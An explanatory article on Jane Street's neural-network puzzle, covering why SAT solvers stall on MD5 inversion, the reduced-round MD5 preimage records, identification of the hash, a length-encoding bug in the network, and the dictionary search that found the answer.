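Here $M$ is one of the message words, $K$ is a constant, "rot" rotates the bits by a fixed number of places, and $F$ combines three registers bit by bit. All additions drop any carry beyond 32 bits. The steps form four rounds of sixteen. Each round has its own function $F$ and uses every message word once. After the last step, MD5 adds the starting values to the registers to produce the hash.

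The hash determines all four registers after step 64. Three of them are the previous $B$, $C$ and $D$, so the solver can use the equation for $B'$ to find the sum $A + M$, but not $A$ or $M$ separately, because the message is unknown. Each step backwards therefore leaves one more register unknown, and after four steps all four are unknown. Working forwards from the fixed starting values, the solver also loses one register per step, since each step adds an unknown message word. That leaves about 56 steps in the middle where no register is known.

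Bounds do not help in those steps because each bit can be 0 or 1 depending on the message, so [0, 1] is already its exact range. Alex's bounds and simplifications could remove the overhead of writing MD5 as a neural network, but they did not make MD5 itself easier to invert.

A narrower input range would have helped a little. If Alex had fixed the length at thirteen characters, twelve of the sixteen words would have been constants. Step 64 uses one of these constants, so the solver could have undone it completely. But step 63 uses characters 9 to 12, which are unknown, so the solver would have faced the same obstacle there.

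### The record for inverting MD5

Cryptographers measure progress on this problem by how many steps of a shortened MD5 they can invert. Sixteen steps are easy to invert because each step's equation can be solved for $M$, so one can choose the first twelve words freely and use the last four to set the four registers to the desired values. From step 17 on, every word has already been used, and changing it to satisfy a later step also changes the result of an earlier step.

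SAT solvers have held the record for inverting MD5 since 2007, when De, Kumarasubramanian and Venkatesan inverted 26 steps. Legendre, Dequen and Krajecki reached 28 steps in 2012, but for only one hash. *Inverting Thanks to SAT Solving*, by the same team, describes a preprocessor that draws inferences from the formula and simplifies it before the solver starts, much as Alex did with the network. In *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, Zaikin (2024) inverted 28 steps for four hashes on a personal computer, including the hash whose 128 bits are all 1.

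The first inversion of 29 steps appeared in Zaikin's *Inverting 29-step MD5 compression function via SAT* (2023). The record was still 29 of the 64 steps when Zaikin (2026), in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256*, repeated the attack with better tools. The times below come from that paper:

| Steps | First inverted | Variables in the formula | Time to find a message |
|---|---|---|---|
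| 27 | 2012 | | 4 seconds on one core |
| 28 | 2012 | 7,168 | 32 minutes on one core |
| 29 | 2023 | 7,392 | 4 days 17 hours on 192 cores |
| 30 | not yet | 7,616 | |

The 29-step formula has 3% more variables than the 28-step formula, but solving it took about 40,000 times as much computing. The number of variables is evidently a poor measure of difficulty here, so Alex's reduction from 200,000 variables to 20,000 is weak evidence that he was close to an answer.

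The table also suggests what his last 20,000 variables were. Each additional step adds 224 variables. If the later steps add the same number, a formula for all 64 steps has about 15,200. A second encoding that Zaikin tested grows by 243 variables per step, which gives about 16,500. Alex had started from a 1.1 GB network without knowing what it computed, and his solver stalled on a formula not much larger than the ones a specialist would write for the whole of MD5. (The comparison is rough, because the specialist formulas would shrink too once a solver started simplifying them.)

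Zaikin also tested which part of a step makes it hard. Removing the function $F$, the rotation, or the addition of $B$ from the last step did not make the problem easier. Only removing the message word helped, and the extra step then added almost no work for the solver. This fits the explanation above that the difficulty comes from words that have to satisfy several steps at once.

He used this observation to build 31 problems with difficulty between that of 28 and 29 steps. In the first, the last step uses only one bit of its message word and replaces the other 31 with zeros. In the second it uses two bits, and so on. He tuned the settings of the solver Kissat on the easier problems, and after two rounds it was about ten times faster on a set of sixteen. For the full 29 steps, a second program split the problem into many smaller ones, which the tuned Kissat worked through in parallel. With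 its default settings, Kissat found nothing in seven days on the same 192 cores. Seven parallel solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition also failed.

Even with this preparation, the difficulty was hard to predict. Zaikin extrapolated from the easier problems and estimated that 29 steps would take the tuned solver 18 days on a single core, but the search took the equivalent of 904 days. He expects 30 steps to require new techniques.

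Sixty-four steps are far beyond this. The computation needed rose by a factor of 480 from 27 to 28 steps and by 40,000 from 28 to 29. If each further step multiplied it by only 480, and one core could test ten million messages per second, then by step 38 the SAT solver would need more computation than trying $2^{128}$ messages at random. These figures come from single runs and depend partly on luck, but the full function has 26 more steps after that, and Zaikin also concludes that SAT solving would eventually take more computation than brute force if the growth continued.

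The shortened problems also omit the padding, so the solver can choose all 512 bits of the block, and each hash has about $2^{384}$ matching messages on average. In the puzzle, at least nine of the block's 64 bytes hold the padding and the length.

MD5 is considered broken because researchers have been able to find collisions, two messages with the same hash, since 2004. Collisions don't help find a message for a given hash. Sasaki and Aoki published an attack on that problem in 2009 that covers all 64 steps, but it takes about $2^{123}$ operations. Further progress may come more from the mathematics of the function than from faster solvers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks of that kind found with an AI model, one on the signature scheme HAWK and one on a shortened version of the cipher AES.

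### Recognising the hash

After many days, Alex stopped trying to solve the formula and thought about the puzzle's author. He reasoned that a SAT solver would probably have cracked a network with random weights, so the author must have chosen a function that resists search. Hash functions are the standard example.

He went back to a plot of the layer widths, which showed a pattern repeated 32 times. When he asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, the answer was that nearly all of them do. That is wrong for the best-known ones, since MD5 and SHA-256 have 64 steps and SHA-1 has 80, but it led him toward the right answer.

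He then ran test strings through the network and compared the second-to-last layer with several common hashes of the same strings, computed by separate programs. Adding $t$ to a pre-activation in the middle group recovers the byte $v$ for this comparison. Only MD5 matched. The probability that sixteen random bytes all match is $2^{-128}$, so a single test string was enough to identify the function.

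Another solver of the puzzle counted 64 repeated sections of 84 layers, each of which processed four characters. This fits MD5 better, since each of its 64 steps uses one four-byte word. It also fits the size of the network if the ReLUs count as layers. Each section then has 42 linear layers, so the 64 sections have 2,688, which leaves 33 for the rest of the network. According to Jane Street, an adder takes about 20 layers. An MD5 step needs one addition before the rotation and another after it, so two adders would account for most of the 42.

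According to Jane Street, Alex's 32 periods each have a length of 48, which would cover only 1,536 linear layers. The 48 may be a misprint for 84, since 32 periods of 84 linear layers also make 2,688. Each period would then contain two steps of MD5.

### A fault in the length calculation

Alex had no proof that the network always computes MD5, and it gave the wrong result for longer inputs. He hoped that the error might make the hash reversible and spent two days tracing it. He had the language model Gemini write an implementation of MD5, recorded the values of each variable in it, and searched every block of the network for neurons with the same values. Using these matches, he could follow a long input to the point where the network's values began to differ from the algorithm's.

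The fault was in the first seven layers, which compute the length of the message in bits and store it in four bytes. A byte holds at most 255, so a length of 384 bits (48 characters) should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0 (384 = 128 + 1 · 256). The network stores 384, 0, 0, 0 instead. When it converts the first number to binary, it sets the upper seven bits to 1 and leaves the remainder, 130, in the lowest bit. The result is 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which represents 130 + 2 + 4 + ... + 128 = 384.

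By this rule the error starts at 32 characters, or 256 bits, where the lowest "bit" is 2. (Jane Street writes in one place that the input has to be longer than 32 characters.) At 55 characters it is 186. If the input range allows all 55 characters, any valid upper bound for this node must be at least 186, although the node is supposed to hold a single bit. The network carries the value through all of its layers and uses it once in each of MD5's four rounds. An interval pass would have given the node a range too wide for a bit, but the node might not have stood out, since interval arithmetic can also give wide ranges to nodes that really are bits.

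Because of the fault, a SAT solver could also have returned a 40-character input that the network accepts but whose MD5 hash is different. Such an input would still satisfy the formula. Alex wrote down a modified version of MD5 that behaves as the network does, but it still looked very hard to reverse. He sent his findings to Jane Street and learned that the bug was accidental.

### The dictionary search

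The puzzle's author had made the input to the hash easy to guess. Small hints in the description and the Python code suggested that it was two lowercase English words joined by a space. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words and found nothing. He tried again with a longer list and found the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

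This search doesn't need the network. The target hash is in the biases, and an ordinary MD5 program is much faster than 2,721 matrix multiplications, by a factor of about a thousand according to another solver. A list of 100,000 words gives ten billion pairs, which a core testing ten million per second can check in about 17 minutes. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* reports a total of 1.2 seconds, but that program first tried phrases from Sutton's essay, so its time is a poor guide to how long the search takes for someone who doesn't suspect the answer.

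"Bitter lesson" is almost certainly not the only input the network accepts. There are about $2^{440}$ inputs of up to 55 bytes and only $2^{128}$ possible hashes, so about $2^{312}$ inputs should give an output of 1. Nearly all of them are meaningless strings of bytes, so if a SAT solver had succeeded with an unrestricted input range, it would very probably have returned one of those.

### What the SAT attempt contributed

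Alex found the answer without using any facts from the SAT solver. He found the target bytes in the biases on the first day, and one of his early plots showed the layer widths. He identified MD5 by running the network on test strings.

The attempt changed Alex's mind about what kind of function the network computed. Jane Street describes the 20,000 remaining variables as a core program that was irreducibly complex and too large for brute force. This led Alex to ask which functions can't be recovered by search. His inference was as much lucky as sound, because solvers also stall on problems that other methods solve easily, such as comparing two scrambled XOR chains. A stall shows only that this solver can't handle this formula, and the cause could be a hash function, a poor encoding or a structure that calls for a different method.

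Once Alex suspected that the input was two English words, he could have added that restriction to the formula. This would have made the problem solvable, but a solver that tries a pair of words and propagates the consequences through 64 steps does the same work as an MD5 program, more slowly.

A solver would have been more useful for checking whether the network really computes MD5, which Alex left open. His map from neurons to variables allows the check to be done one block at a time. For each block, the solver would look for values of the four registers and the message word that lead to a different result from the corresponding step of MD5. Each formula covers about one sixty-fourth of the network, and none requires the solver to work out a message from a hash. If the solver showed that no such values exist for any block, that would prove the 64 blocks correct for every input made up of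 proper bits. For the first seven layers, the same check would have produced a counterexample of at least 32 characters, and Alex could have found the bug without tracing it by hand.
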